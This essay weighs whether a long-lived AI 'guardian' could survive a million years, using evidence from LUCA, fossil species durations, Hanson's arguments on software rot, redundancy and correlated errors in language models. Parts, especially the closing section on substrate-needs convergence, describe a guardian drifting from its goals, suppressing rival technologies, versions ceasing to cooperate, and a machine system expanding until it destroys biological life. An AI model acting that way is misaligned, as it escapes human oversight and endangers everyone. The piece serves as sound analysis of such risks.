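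The genetic code is especially well protected because so much else depends on it. A cell that started reading one common codon differently would put the wrong amino acid into thousands of proteins, and would almost certainly die. A change to a single gene is much less dangerous, and most of LUCA's genes are less well preserved than the code. Moody and colleagues estimate that LUCA had about 2,600 proteins, but could identify only 399 gene families that it probably had. *Physiology, phylogeny, and LUCA* (Martin, Weiss and colleagues, 2016) explains that microbes have swapped genes and the genes' sequences have gradually diverged, which has erased much of the record.

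Most of LUCA's descendants have also lost its way of life. LUCA probably lived without oxygen, in conditions where a person would suffocate within minutes, and got its energy from hydrogen and carbon dioxide. Selection preserved whatever each generation needed to survive and reproduce, and the rest was lost. A lineage of AI guardians could lose its original goal in the same way.

### The lineages that ended

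No living thing has an ancestor that died childless, so survivorship bias makes the germline look much more reliable than it is.

According to Moody and colleagues, LUCA was part of an established ecosystem and shared the early Earth with other lineages that have no known living descendants. Some of those lineages may have passed a few genes to LUCA's descendants before dying out.

Such endings should be very common, as a simple model shows. Suppose every cell has a 50% chance of dying before it divides and a 50% chance of dividing in two, with no differences in quality between cells. Each cell then leaves one daughter on average, which keeps the total number of cells steady. After 1,000 generations, only about 1 in 500 of the original cells will have any descendants. After a million generations, only about 1 in 500,000 will. The survivors would have lasted entirely by luck, like the oldest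 trees in the imaginary bristlecone forest.

Real lineages differ in their ability to survive, so those that lasted the past four billion years were probably better than average as well as lucky. Even so, the line of a single microbe picked at random in LUCA's time would almost certainly have ended within a few thousand generations. The 4.2-billion-year figure describes only lineages that survived, and a guardian's designers would have to choose theirs in advance.

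Life as a whole started at least once on Earth and hasn't ended, but that is a sample of one. It also has the same bias as humanity's own survival record, since people could only have evolved on a planet where life had lasted.

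## How long do species last, and do they wear out?

Fossils give a fairer sample than the germline does, because extinct lineages leave fossils too. More than 99% of the species that have ever existed are extinct, so researchers can estimate how long a typical species lasted instead of looking only at survivors. Most estimates of the average fall between half a million and ten million years. A species here corresponds to a population of AI guardians.

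### From the first fossil to the last

The simplest way to estimate a species' duration is to take the time between its first and last known fossils. *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion* (Žliobaitė, 2024) illustrates this method with ten genera (groups of closely related species) of hoofed mammals. The longest-lasting genus, an extinct kind of wild cattle, spans 3.12 million years. Three others have a duration of zero because the data contain only one find of each. One of them is *Ammotragus*, the Barbary sheep, which still lives in North Africa.

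The other method is to count extinctions. A species-year is one species existing for one year, so 10,000 species over a century add up to a million species-years. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* uses a background rate (the rate in normal times) of two extinctions per 10,000 vertebrate species per century. That is two extinctions per million species-years, so if the risk of extinction is constant, a species lasts 500,000 years on average.

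### What the fossils miss

Very few animals become fossils that anyone finds. When Žliobaitė simulated a fossil record for goat-sized mammals, the results looked realistic if each animal had between a 1 in 100 billion and a 1 in 10 trillion chance of appearing in the record.

A species almost always arose before its first known fossil and died out after its last, so gaps in the fossil record make durations look too short. Suppose a species lives for a million years and leaves one findable fossil every 200,000 years on average. The fossils will typically miss nearly 200,000 years at each end, so the species will seem to have lasted only about 600,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite a correction for incomplete sampling that raises the median duration of hominin species (humans and their closest extinct relatives) from about 620,000 years to 970,000.

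Undiscovered species cause the opposite error. In the same example, a species that lasted only 100,000 years would have a 61% chance of leaving no findable fossil. Rare and short-lived species therefore tend to be missing from the sample, which makes the estimated average lifespan too long.

In a pseudoextinction, a species seems to die out, but its lineage has only evolved gradually and been given a new name. Pseudoextinctions may affect some groups more than others. Smits (2017), in *Remodeling the Fossil Record*, points out that omnivorous mammals have few distinctive features, so researchers might mistake a slowly changing line of them for a single long-lived species.

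### Where "about a million years" comes from

The most familiar figure for how long a species lasts is about a million years. *Time that a recognized taxa in the fossil record lives*, an entry in the BioNumbers database of biological figures, quotes De Vos and colleagues on its origin. The fossil record suggested that recognised species and other named groups last from 1 to 10 million years. In 1995, Pimm and colleagues deliberately chose the shorter duration, which gives one extinction per million species-years, and called it a "benchmark". De Vos and colleagues described it as a "superficial estimate". It was still a cautious choice for conservation, because a high background extinction rate makes modern losses look less unusual.

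Estimates for mammals vary widely. From fossils, Barnosky and colleagues got a median rate as high as 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, while Foote and Raup got 0.4. Arbour and Santana estimated rates for primates from family trees built from the DNA of living species. De Vos and colleagues also used such trees, for mammals in general, and got a much lower rate. Critics distrust this method because the trees contain no extinct species. In 1970, the palaeontologist James Valentine suggested that marine invertebrate species last 5 to 10 million years. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these figures, assuming a constant hazard.

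| Estimate by | Group | Extinctions per million species-years | Mean duration | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnosky and colleagues | Mammals, from fossils | 1.8 | 560,000 years | 17% |
| Pimm and colleagues | Benchmark for all groups | 1 | 1 million years | 37% |
| Foote and Raup | Mammals, from fossils | 0.4 | 2.5 million years | 67% |
| Arbour and Santana | Primates, from DNA | 0.22 to 0.36 | 2.8 to 4.6 million years | 70% to 80% |
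| Valentine | Marine invertebrates | 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 to 10 million years | 82% to 90% |
| De Vos and colleagues | Mammals, from DNA | 0.023 | 43 million years | 98% |

A reasonable summary is that mammal species last roughly 1 to 3 million years. Marine invertebrate species often last several times longer, and a species at the top of Valentine's range just meets the target of a 90% chance of lasting a million years. Foote and Raup's extinction rate for mammals is only about four times too high to meet that target, while even the lowest death rate for hydra was about 9,500 times too high.

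Many researchers count genera instead, because it is easier to tell which genus a fossil belongs to than which species. A genus survives until its last species dies, so its duration can be much longer than a species's. BioNumbers' *Marine extinction rates for the last few million years* gives a recent loss of about 1% of sea urchin genera per million years, which implies a mean duration of 100 million years. The rate for brachiopods, shellfish that look a little like clams, is ten times lower and implies a billion years, about twice as long as brachiopods have existed. Like the 1,400-year figure for hydra, the billion years comes from projecting a short, calm period far into the future.

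### Van Valen's law and the Red Queen

In 1973, the American biologist Leigh Van Valen used fossils to test whether species and larger groups become more likely to die out as they age. For each group, he plotted the share of its members that survived to each age. On a logarithmic vertical axis, the line is straight if the risk of extinction stays constant with age, bends downwards if the risk rises, and flattens out if it falls.

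The survivorship curves were roughly straight. Van Valen's *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves* (1979) restated that the probability of extinction had stayed constant, within the margin of error, in all or almost all groups of ecologically similar organisms with data. The probability differed between groups, so a clam species might be much safer than a mammal species, but an old clam species was no more likely to die out than a new one. This pattern became known as the law of constant extinction.

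A species might not wear out, since it constantly replaces its members. But it is harder to explain why its risk of extinction doesn't fall as it ages. Natural selection keeps adapting a species to its surroundings, so one that has had five million years to adapt should have an advantage over a newcomer.

Van Valen's answer was that a species' competitors, predators and parasites are adapting too. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Species compete for a fixed supply of resources, so one can gain only if others lose. Žliobaitė (2024), in *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems*, quotes Van Valen's conclusion that no species can ever win and that "new adversaries grinningly replace the losers". A new competitor can be a close relative, or even a descendant, that has inherited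 most of the same adaptations, so the older species gets little advantage from having had longer to adapt.

Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013) dispute that species compete for a fixed supply of resources. They argue that cooperation among species makes ecosystems more productive, which leaves more to share. They think the Red Queen applies only in a few unusual circumstances.

Under the law, a species' diet, habitat and location can still affect its risk of extinction, even if its age doesn't.

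### Do old mammal species die out more often?

Smits analysed about 2,000 species of North American mammals from the past 66 million years, in work that first appeared as a journal article in 2015. The analysis used a common formula for a hazard that can change with age:

h(t) = (α/σ) · (t/σ)^(α − 1)

Here t is the species' age and σ sets the timescale. The hazard is constant if α is 1, rises with age if α is above 1, and falls with age if α is below 1.

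The estimate of α was 1.29, with a 95% range of 1.23 to 1.36, so older species were somewhat more likely to die out. At that value, doubling a species' age raises its hazard by 22%, and a species ten times older than another has about twice the hazard. Species therefore age much more mildly than the US men described earlier, whose death rate doubles every eight years.

Even this mild rise may not be real. Smits sorted fossils into periods of two million years, which is about as long as many mammal species last, and warned that the coarse dating might have produced the rise. The model also fitted poorly for species that lasted more than about six million years. If the rise is real, one possible cause is that younger species outcompete older ones.

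Žliobaitė's analysis found no such rise. It used a worldwide database of fossil mammals to test whether a rising, constant or falling hazard best fitted the survival of species in each order, such as rodents or primates. A constant hazard fitted best in 16 of the 19 orders with enough data, including the six largest. A rising hazard fitted best in the other three, which had far fewer fossils.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the test only picked the closest of three hazard shapes. A hazard that rose as gently as Smits estimated would probably still be closer to the constant shape than to the steeply rising one. Neither result suggests that mammal species wear out the way individual mammals do.

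### Why old sea creatures seem safer

Older marine genera often seem less likely to die out than younger ones. Finnegan, Payne and Wang (2008), in *The Red Queen revisited*, found this pattern in most periods of the past 540 million years or so. Older genera tend to contain more species and cover a larger area, but the pattern remained after the researchers allowed for both. It was strongest among the youngest genera and disappeared among older ones. The researchers couldn't rule out that it came from how people collect and classify fossils.

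In 2023, James Saulsbury and colleagues proposed that chance alone could make young species more vulnerable to extinction. The University of Kansas's *Scientists may have cracked the 'aging process' in species* (2024) explains their argument, which uses an ecological model called neutral theory. The model treats species as ecologically similar competitors whose numbers rise and fall more or less at random. A new species starts with a small population, which bad luck can easily wipe out. If the population grows, the species becomes safer, though competitors can still replace it. The model closely matched the lifespans of graptoloid species, extinct animals that drifted in ancient seas.

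Johnson (2025), in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory*, objected that many other theories could match them too. To show this, Johnson wrote a model in which species don't compete with each other at all:

dX = rX dt + σX dW

X is the size of a population, r is its growth rate, and the last term represents random environmental changes of strength σ. The population can't rise above a fixed limit, K. This model can also predict that young species are more likely to die out, so a good match to the fossils doesn't show that neutral theory is right. Johnson also doubted that young species are generally at higher risk.

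Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026), in *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, offer the simpler explanation that genera may never get safer and the fragile ones may just die first. They simulated a fossil record in which each marine genus had a fixed toughness. At each boundary between geological periods, they removed as many genera as had really died out, starting with the weakest.

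Old genera in the simulation survived better than young ones, as they do in the real record, but the gap was too large because a genus that had survived one crisis was certain to survive any milder one. So the researchers added luck, a random factor that raised or lowered each genus's toughness at each boundary. With the best setting for luck, the model explained 64% of the variation in survival, compared with 25% without it. About 57% of the simulated extinctions hit genera tough enough to have survived with average luck.

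Letting toughness grow or shrink steadily with age hardly improved the match, and the best rate of change was practically zero. Individual genera might still get stronger or weaker over time, but that isn't needed to explain the overall pattern. Most of the safety of old marine genera could therefore come from the same effect as in the earlier example of a guardian with an unknown hazard.

### When age becomes a disadvantage

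Toughness against familiar dangers doesn't always help with new ones. Tikhonov and colleagues identified two fairly mild events, about 282 and 245 million years ago, that killed 12% and 14% of marine genera. The genera that died out included an unusually large number of very old ones, which had already survived many other crises. Surviving these two events probably required a different kind of toughness.

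Old lineages of insects and dinosaurs also did badly in some crises. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* found that age had no effect on extinction risk in calm periods before and after the end-Permian mass extinction, about 252 million years ago. During the crisis, α was about 9, with a range of 2.4 to 18.7. Even at 2.4, doubling a lineage's age would multiply its extinction hazard by 2.6. The researchers suggest that the old lineages had adapted to the conditions before the crisis.

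*Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact* found a weaker version of this pattern. Age had no clear effect on dinosaur extinctions before 76 million years ago. During the dinosaurs' last ten million years, however, α was about 1.5, so doubling a species' age raised its hazard by about 39%.

Even if a guardian's risk of failure stays constant over time under familiar conditions, it might not under new ones, just as the hydra aged only in the cold. The guardian's long adaptation to the old conditions might even make it more likely to fail under the new ones.

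### The value of living in many places

A wide geographic range is the best-supported predictor that a species will last a long time. A flood, a disease or a new predator can wipe out a species that lives in one valley, but will rarely reach every population of a species spread across a continent.

In Smits's data on North American mammals, species whose range was two standard deviations larger lasted about 50% longer on average. Ground-dwelling species lasted about 24% longer than tree-dwelling ones, and omnivores about 18% longer than herbivores. These percentages are calculated from the published coefficients. Body size made almost no difference. The estimate for omnivores is quite uncertain. It gives some support to the old idea that unspecialised species survive better, but far less than Robin Hanson's claim that generalist species do not decay needs.

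These traits leave a lot of the variation unexplained. In Smits's model, differences between individual species accounted for about 80% of this remainder, and ancestry and the period in which a species arose accounted for the rest.

Smits also studied 1,130 genera of brachiopods and found that a wide geographic range mattered more when extinction was more intense. David Jablonski had earlier studied bivalves, the group that includes clams and oysters. He found that some other useful traits stopped helping in the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs, but a wide range still helped.

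A wide geographic range helps a species last, but cause and effect are hard to separate. A species that lasts longer has more time to spread, and a widespread species leaves more fossils, which makes its measured duration longer. Žliobaitė found only a very mild correlation between duration and maximum range in fossil mammals, and noted that some widespread species were short-lived while some long-lived ones never spread far.

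A large population may protect a species less than a wide geographic range does. *Abundance does not predict extinction risk in the fossil record* found that common species of radiolarians, a type of single-celled plankton, didn't last longer than rare ones. If the same holds for a guardian, its designers should care more about how widely they spread its copies than about how many they make, since one fire could destroy a thousand copies kept in one building.

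### How mass extinctions affect the average

There have been five major mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, or 18 counting smaller ones. Mass extinctions have little effect on how long the average species lasts, because most species arise and die out between them. If each of the big five killed three quarters of all species, together they would add about 0.013 extinctions per million species-years when averaged over the whole period, or about 3% of Foote and Raup's rate for mammals.

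Mass extinctions matter much more to something that has to last longer. The same hazard would be about 12% of the total that a guardian could face and still have a 90% chance of lasting a million years. Over a billion years, it would leave a survival chance of about 1 in 370,000, even if nothing else went wrong. We can therefore learn little from averages for species about the dangers that would dominate over a billion years, because few species last long enough to face them.

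The average also depends on the period. Kröger, Franeck and Rasmussen (2019), in *The evolutionary dynamics of the early Palaeozoic marine biodiversity accumulation*, found that one measure of life expectancy for marine genera rose from 5 million years in the late Cambrian to more than 10 million in the Ordovician and Silurian, the two periods that followed.

Today's extinction rate is far above any normal background rate. *Vertebrates on the brink* considers 29,400 vertebrate species. At a background rate of two extinctions per million species-years, about nine of them would be expected to die out between 1900 and 2050. About 543 vertebrate species had already disappeared by the time of the study.

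### What this implies for human extinction

Writers on existential risk use species durations to check how likely humanity is to die out from natural causes. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the total natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or about 1 in a million per year, which is the same as Pimm's benchmark.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues set their upper limits by calculating how likely humanity's survival so far would have been under different hazards. With an annual hazard of 1 in 87,000, humanity would have had a 10% chance of lasting 200,000 years, so a higher hazard is unlikely. With a hazard of 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been less than one in a million, so they treated anything higher as practically impossible. The true hazard could be much lower than either limit. A fossil from Morocco suggests that *Homo sapiens* is about 315,000 years old, which would lower the first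 limit to 1 in 137,000.

The researchers thought survivorship bias was a minor problem. If the extinction hazard had been very high, the few human species that survived long enough to produce scientists would mostly have done so early, and those scientists would see a short history behind them. A long history is therefore still evidence of a low hazard. In the researchers' simplest model, the bias could raise the upper limit on the hazard from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000 at most. The argument fails if scientists can't appear until a species has existed for a fixed period of nearly 200,000 years, but they found that implausible.

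Other evidence fits these limits. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and asteroids at least 5 km across hit the Earth only about once every 6 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions are harder to reconcile with the limits, because by one estimate they happen every 17,000 years. But people in South Africa thrived both before and after the largest eruption of the past two million years, which happened 74,000 years ago.

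Humans also have many of the traits that help species last, including a huge range, a large population and a varied diet. *Extinction of the human species* points out that to cause human extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill almost everyone across many different environments and leave the survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

None of this applies to dangers that people have created. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to human extinction, the risk that year would have been more than four times their most cautious limit for natural extinction risk. Ord estimates the total existential risk over the next century at 1 in 6, almost all of it from human activity.

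### What these figures leave out for a guardian

Species durations measure how well populations survive mostly natural hazards. A guardian might also face sabotage, faulty updates, or a government that decided to switch it off, and the fossil record has nothing comparable. Its copies might also be much more alike than the members of a species. A disease that kills most of a species often spares a few individuals with unusual genes, but identical copies would lack that protection against a common-cause failure such as a software flaw.

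The Red Queen hypothesis might not apply either, because Goertzel's nanny AI would suppress rival technologies and so wouldn't have to compete with ones that constantly improve. That would remove one source of danger, but also the pressure that keeps a species adapting.

A new guardian would also lack a long record of survival. After its first century, the calculation that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used for humanity would show only that its annual hazard was probably below 1 in 43. Showing with the same confidence that the hazard was below 1 in 9.5 million would require about 22 million years of survival.

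## Can a single guardian use the methods by which lineages last?

Germlines and species outlast bodies because they can survive losing most of their members. A single guardian can't last this way because it has no other members to carry on. The economist and former AI researcher Robin Hanson thinks this would be a serious problem for anything that governs the whole world. In blog posts over more than a decade, he has argued that complex systems decay as they adapt, and that the only remedy with a long record of success is competition, which replaces decayed systems with fresh ones.

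### Why Hanson expects a guardian to rot

Hanson uses "rot" to mean a loss of function with age, especially of the ability to change. In *What Makes Stuff Rot?*, he writes, "Life grows, but living things die." Organisms, firms and empires rise and then decline, while the biosphere and human civilisation as a whole keep improving.

Hanson's best-understood example is software. *Rot*, an episode of Minds Almost Meeting, the podcast he hosts with the philosopher Agnes Callard, explains how software rots. Engineers try to build a program out of modules that they can change separately. But when the hardware changes or customers want a new feature, the engineers usually have to make matching changes in several modules at once. Those modules have to keep matching from then on, so every later change involves more of the program. The program becomes steadily harder to modify, even if every bit of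 the stored file stays intact. Engineers can "refactor" it, or simplify its structure, but Hanson says that this works less well when repeated. Eventually they throw the program away and start over.

A guardian would have to adapt to threats its builders never foresaw, and on Hanson's account each adaptation would make the next one harder. When a firm can no longer adapt well, a younger firm takes its customers, but a guardian would have no rival to replace it. *What Makes Stuff Rot?* makes this argument about global institutions in general. They face little outside competition, so the pressure to improve must come mainly from inside. If they also suppress internal dissent, they could last a very long time while working badly. *Will World Government Rot?* leaves open whether a very simple, modular system could avoid this decline.

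A lack of rivals would also hide the decay. Hanson points out on the podcast that armies often fight badly after a long peace because nothing has tested them. A guardian might face a serious threat only once in several centuries. If it had lost half its ability to deal with one, people might not find out until the threat arrived.

### Does everything without rivals decay?

Hanson's general claim goes too far in places. *Will World Government Rot?* cites evidence that the death rate of firms doesn't depend on their age, and counts firms as rotting only because older ones grow more slowly. *Beware Macro Decay Modes* states that whole species have decayed too, despite natural selection within them. But the fossil record suggests that most mammal species die out at a roughly constant rate, whatever their age, so they can go extinct without having decayed.

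Competition doesn't guarantee improvement either. *Beware Macro Decay Modes* notes that Mars and Venus may once have had life and lost it, and that natural selection can break down.

The computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2015) disputed the claim about software. He restated it as "Hanson's law of computing", under which people can modify any program, including an advanced AI, only so many times before it crumbles. He thought programs mostly fail because people stop updating them while everything around them changes. A reply on Lemire's blog adds that people who maintain code well gradually replace it, as a body replaces its cells, and that "change itself is not aging".

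Hanson answered in *Why Does Software Rot?* that Lemire's examples had lasted because their basic structure suited a stable problem, so nobody had needed to change that structure. In *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), a podcast interview, he still held that large programs inevitably rot.

The two views are compatible enough to suggest a design for a guardian. Hanson's example of code that doesn't rot is a library for matrix arithmetic, which still works after decades because the definition of a matrix doesn't change. A guardian's engineers could put whatever should never change, such as the rules for replacing faulty copies, into a small core of this kind. They could regularly rebuild from scratch the parts that deal with new threats. According to Hanson, Google rewrites basically all of its software every three years.

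Another way to avoid rot would be to stop the world from changing. Hanson fears that a world government would do this to protect its own agencies. Callard asked why that would be so bad if everybody stopped changing at once, since no rival would be left to overtake them. Hanson answered that a civilisation from another star might eventually arrive and conquer one that had stopped changing. Asteroids, volcanoes and diseases are a more pressing problem for a guardian that has to last a million years, because they would keep changing the world even if people stopped.

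### The price that evolution pays

Hanson sees some generalist species, which can live in varied and changing conditions, as one clear exception to rot. If every lineage became less adaptable as it adapted, life as a whole would have got worse at coping with change, and eventually all living things would descend from a few species that had stayed unchanged in stable refuges. Neither has happened, so Hanson infers that some level of life doesn't rot. But individual animals do, which suggests that evolution never produced a way to prevent rot without major drawbacks. Hanson guesses that the surviving lineages have continually borne those drawbacks, and that the lineages that didn't died out.

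Readers of Hanson's blog objected that generalists may just have been lucky, or may look durable only because changing conditions keep removing the specialists. The fossil evidence for a generalist advantage is also thin, since omnivorous mammals showed only a small and uncertain benefit. The point about waste is more convincing. One reader noted that fish produce thousands of offspring to replace themselves once. Another, who works with yeast, explained that a system that survives by copying needs only some of its copies to succeed, whereas one that survives by repair needs every major repair to succeed.

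Suppose that a guardian has to renew itself every century, and that each renewal has a 10% chance of destroying it. After seven centuries it will probably be gone. Now suppose that each guardian instead has a 90% chance of leaving two working successors and a 10% chance of leaving none. The probability q that its line ever ends satisfies

q = 0.1 + 0.9q²

The relevant solution is q = 1/9, so the line has an 89% chance of never ending. With ten guardians at the start, the chance that all ten lines end is about 1 in 3.5 billion. All of the improvement comes from having spare branches, since the renewals are no more reliable than before. The calculation assumes that the population can keep growing and that the branches fail independently.

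Some readers thought Hanson had overlooked engineering, since people keep bridges and ships in use by replacing worn parts, without the bridges or ships competing to survive. Hanson replied that such things still decay unless somebody maintains them. This is less of a problem for a guardian, which could maintain itself as long as its inspectors kept working.

### What kind of living thing would a guardian be?

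A guardian's design would determine how many of these methods it could use. One integrated mind would be like a single organism. A series of such minds, each building the next, would be like a germline without side branches, so every handover would have to work.

Many identical copies of a guardian would be closer to a clone, such as a hydra and all its buds, than to a species. The copies could replace one another after accidents, and they could compare themselves with each other and delete any that had become corrupted. This is a form of selection that can preserve the original design, but it can't improve the design or reveal a flaw that every copy has. If the copies were in such close contact that they effectively thought as one, the guardian would be an organism again, however many machines it ran on, and all the copies might go wrong together.

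Only a group of differing versions would really resemble a species, because some could survive what destroyed the others and then replace them.

### How much do extra copies help?

Suppose a guardian has ten copies, each with a 1% chance of failing in any year, and replaces failed copies at the end of each year. If the copies fail independently, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. The guardian would last 10²⁰ years on average, about 7 billion times the age of the universe. Without replacement, the last of the ten copies would fail after about 290 years on average.

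A single cause, such as a flaw in their shared software or a stolen password that works on all of them, could also destroy all ten copies at once. If the probability of this is 10⁻⁵ a year, the mean life falls to about 100,000 years, and the chance of lasting a million years is exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000.

| Copies | Mean life if all failures are independent | Mean life with the shared cause |
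|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years | 100 years |
| 2 | 10,000 years | 9,100 years |
| 3 | 1 million years | 91,000 years |
| 4 | 100 million years | 100,000 years |
| 10 | 10²⁰ years | 100,000 years |

Copies beyond the third add very little. No number of them would give a 90% chance of lasting a million years unless engineers also made the shared cause of failure about 95 times rarer.

Even this example is optimistic, because only one in a thousand of each copy's failures comes from the shared cause. Reliability engineers who lack better data often assume a share between 1% and 10%. The guardian would last 10,000 years on average at 1%, and 1,000 years at 10%.

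In *A Rubicon*, an essay on computer security, Geer explains that redundancy works well against parts that wear out but increases the risk from intelligent opponents, because every copy has the same vulnerability. Geer proposes performing the same function with different mechanisms that don't fail in the same way.

### Bananas and potatoes

Farmers have already tried relying on huge numbers of identical copies. In the first half of the twentieth century, the main export banana was the Gros Michel. It has no usable seeds, so growers planted shoots cut from existing plants, and their plantations were practically one genetic individual repeated millions of times. Panama disease, caused by a soil fungus that blocks the plant's water supply, spread through the plantations over several decades. By the 1960s, exporters had largely switched from Gros Michel to the Cavendish, which resisted that strain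 of the fungus.

The Cavendish is also a clone, and a newer strain of the disease that kills it has now spread from Asia to Africa and Latin America. Gros Michel still survives on farms the disease hasn't reached, so distance can protect even identical copies from a threat that has to spread from place to place.

In Ireland in the 1840s, millions of poor people lived mainly on potatoes, and many grew a variety called the Lumper. Potatoes grow from pieces of older potatoes, so the Lumpers were clones too. Blight, a disease caused by a fungus-like microbe, arrived in 1845 and ruined most of the 1846 crop. About a million people died in the famine, which poverty and government policy made much deadlier.

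Planting more kinds of potato would probably not have saved the harvest, because blight also attacked the other varieties then common in Europe. Oats would have been a better safeguard. Breeders later found strong resistance in wild relatives of the potato from Mexico. Varieties that differ in name and even appearance can still share a critical weakness.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) accepts that planting a single crop raises the risk of total failure, but warns against condemning shared algorithms through "a quick analogy with agriculture". It discusses decisions such as hiring and lending, where using one algorithm everywhere can also have benefits. The analogy is stronger for a guardian, because total failure is the main thing its designers have to prevent. Unlike banana growers, engineers could correct a known flaw in every copy within hours, though the same update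 system could spread a new flaw just as quickly.

### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

Designers could try to avoid shared flaws by building a guardian from several AI models made by different companies. Evidence from current models suggests this would help much less than one might expect.

Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often pairs of models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In a set of 71 models, pairs that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. In a second set of 349 models, where questions had more answer choices, the figures were 42% and 13%. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any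 connection.

Models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, tended to share more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture. If that trend continues, the models capable enough to serve as guardians might be the least independent. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes one proposed explanation, that larger models converge on similar internal representations of the world.

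Shared errors also weaken inspection. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. In their hiring simulation, each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% under independent random rankings. Some of that gap is reasonable, since a weak applicant should do badly everywhere. But if one version of a guardian overlooked a threat, the other versions could overlook it too.

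Newer work puts a number on how little extra models add. If the errors of n models have an average correlation of ρ, averaging their answers is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

N = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on estimating unfamiliar quantities and found a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different models. At that correlation, thirty answers give as much information as about 1.65 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would give only as much as 1/0.591, or about 1.7. Mistakes in the answer key could make models appear to share errors, but removing the suspect questions changed the shared error by only about 5%.

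Voting can even be less accurate than using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting gave no way to identify which one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) does cite a finding that mixing models makes shared failures less common, though reliability improved by less than half as much as it would have if the models failed independently.

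Superficial differences between models do little to make their errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two AI judges that had the same base model and training method but different random starting points. The second judge was worth only 0.11 of an independent one. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two different models with the most similar errors came from different companies. In that experiment, it helped to pair a model that was reluctant to reach a verdict with one that was decisive.

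All of these studies measure wrong answers on tests, not the breakdown of a whole system, so their correlations can't be used directly in the table of mean lives. Their models also came from companies that train on much of the same text with similar methods. Engineers who set out to make versions differ might get lower correlations, especially if they measured the overlap in errors directly. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a program that learned how to combine 15 models' forecasts tended to give more weight to models with unusual errors, and almost no extra weight to accurate ones. Designers could choose a guardian's versions in a similar way. But *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found little diversity to exploit among models from 20 providers.

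### What variety costs

Extra versions of a guardian protect people when a failed version just stops working, but they can increase the risk when a failed version does something harmful. Suppose again that each of ten versions has an independent 1% chance of going wrong in a year. If any one of them could cause a catastrophe alone, the yearly risk would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or almost 10%, compared with 1% for a single guardian.

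Requiring six of the ten versions to agree before any of them acts would cut the risk of a harmful decision to about 1 in 5 billion a year. But the others would have to be able to stop a version that broke the rule, and a fight between superintelligent machines might be as dangerous as anything they were guarding against. Voting also takes time, and versions that differed enough to have separate weaknesses would probably also disagree about real emergencies.

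Keeping the versions different could be hard. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports experiments in which language models were much better than people at settling on the same choice, but much worse at deliberately making different ones. Competition doesn't reliably create variety. Callard told Hanson that competition for jobs and publications in philosophy had made applicants and papers more alike. Competition among a guardian's versions could also reward those that stopped cooperating, as it does among the cells of a body.

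Another drawback of selection is that it works only if some versions fail, so the more reliable the versions are, the less it can do to keep them reliable. Ten versions that each have a 1% chance of failing per year would produce one failure every ten years on average, which would give selection some failures to act on. But if each version were reliable enough to meet the million-year target alone, with about a 1 in 10 million chance of failing per year, the ten together would produce about one failure every million years.

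Hanson faces the same problem with human cultures. In October he warned that civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find "new ways to drive adaptation besides mass death and fragmentation" (Hanson, 2026). On the podcast, he had asked how little competition would be enough to prevent rot, and suggested something like a sports league, which fixes the rules but lets teams train as they like.

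Versions of a guardian could compete in simulated disasters, with the best performers taking over the real job for the next century. A version that failed a drill would lose its turn, and nobody would die. The drills would also reveal decay during long quiet periods. But they would select for skill at drills, which could improve without making the versions any better at protecting people.

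## Can a system that survives by changing keep its original goals?

A lineage counts as surviving no matter what it turns into, but a guardian that lasted a million years and stopped protecting people after the first thousand would have failed. Natural selection preserves features that help organisms reproduce, such as the genetic code. It would preserve a guardian's purpose only if losing that purpose were fatal to the guardian, and it probably wouldn't be. Protecting people uses energy and computing power, so a guardian might survive more easily if it stopped. Something other than selection for survival would have to preserve its goals.

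### The argument that goals must drift

The most pessimistic view is substrate-needs convergence, a theory that Forrest Landry developed and Remmelt Ellen has explained in several pieces. According to the theory, advanced machines will gradually come to serve the needs of their substrate, the physical material they are made of, instead of the goals people gave them. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a short introduction, limits the claim to machine systems that can maintain themselves without people, which would probably include a guardian that had to outlast whole civilisations.

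*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* sets out the argument in nine steps. In simplified form, they are:

1. No system can fully sense, predict or control its surroundings.
2. A machine that repairs, upgrades or copies itself will cause effects that it can't foresee.
3. Some of its new parts will therefore grow more than it intended.
4. Selection favours those parts over parts that stick to the original goals.
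5. Stopping this would take more control than any system can have.
6. The parts that best serve their own needs gradually replace the rest.
7. The conditions that machines need are incompatible with life.
8. Machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. The machine system therefore expands until it has destroyed all biological life, whatever its original goals were.

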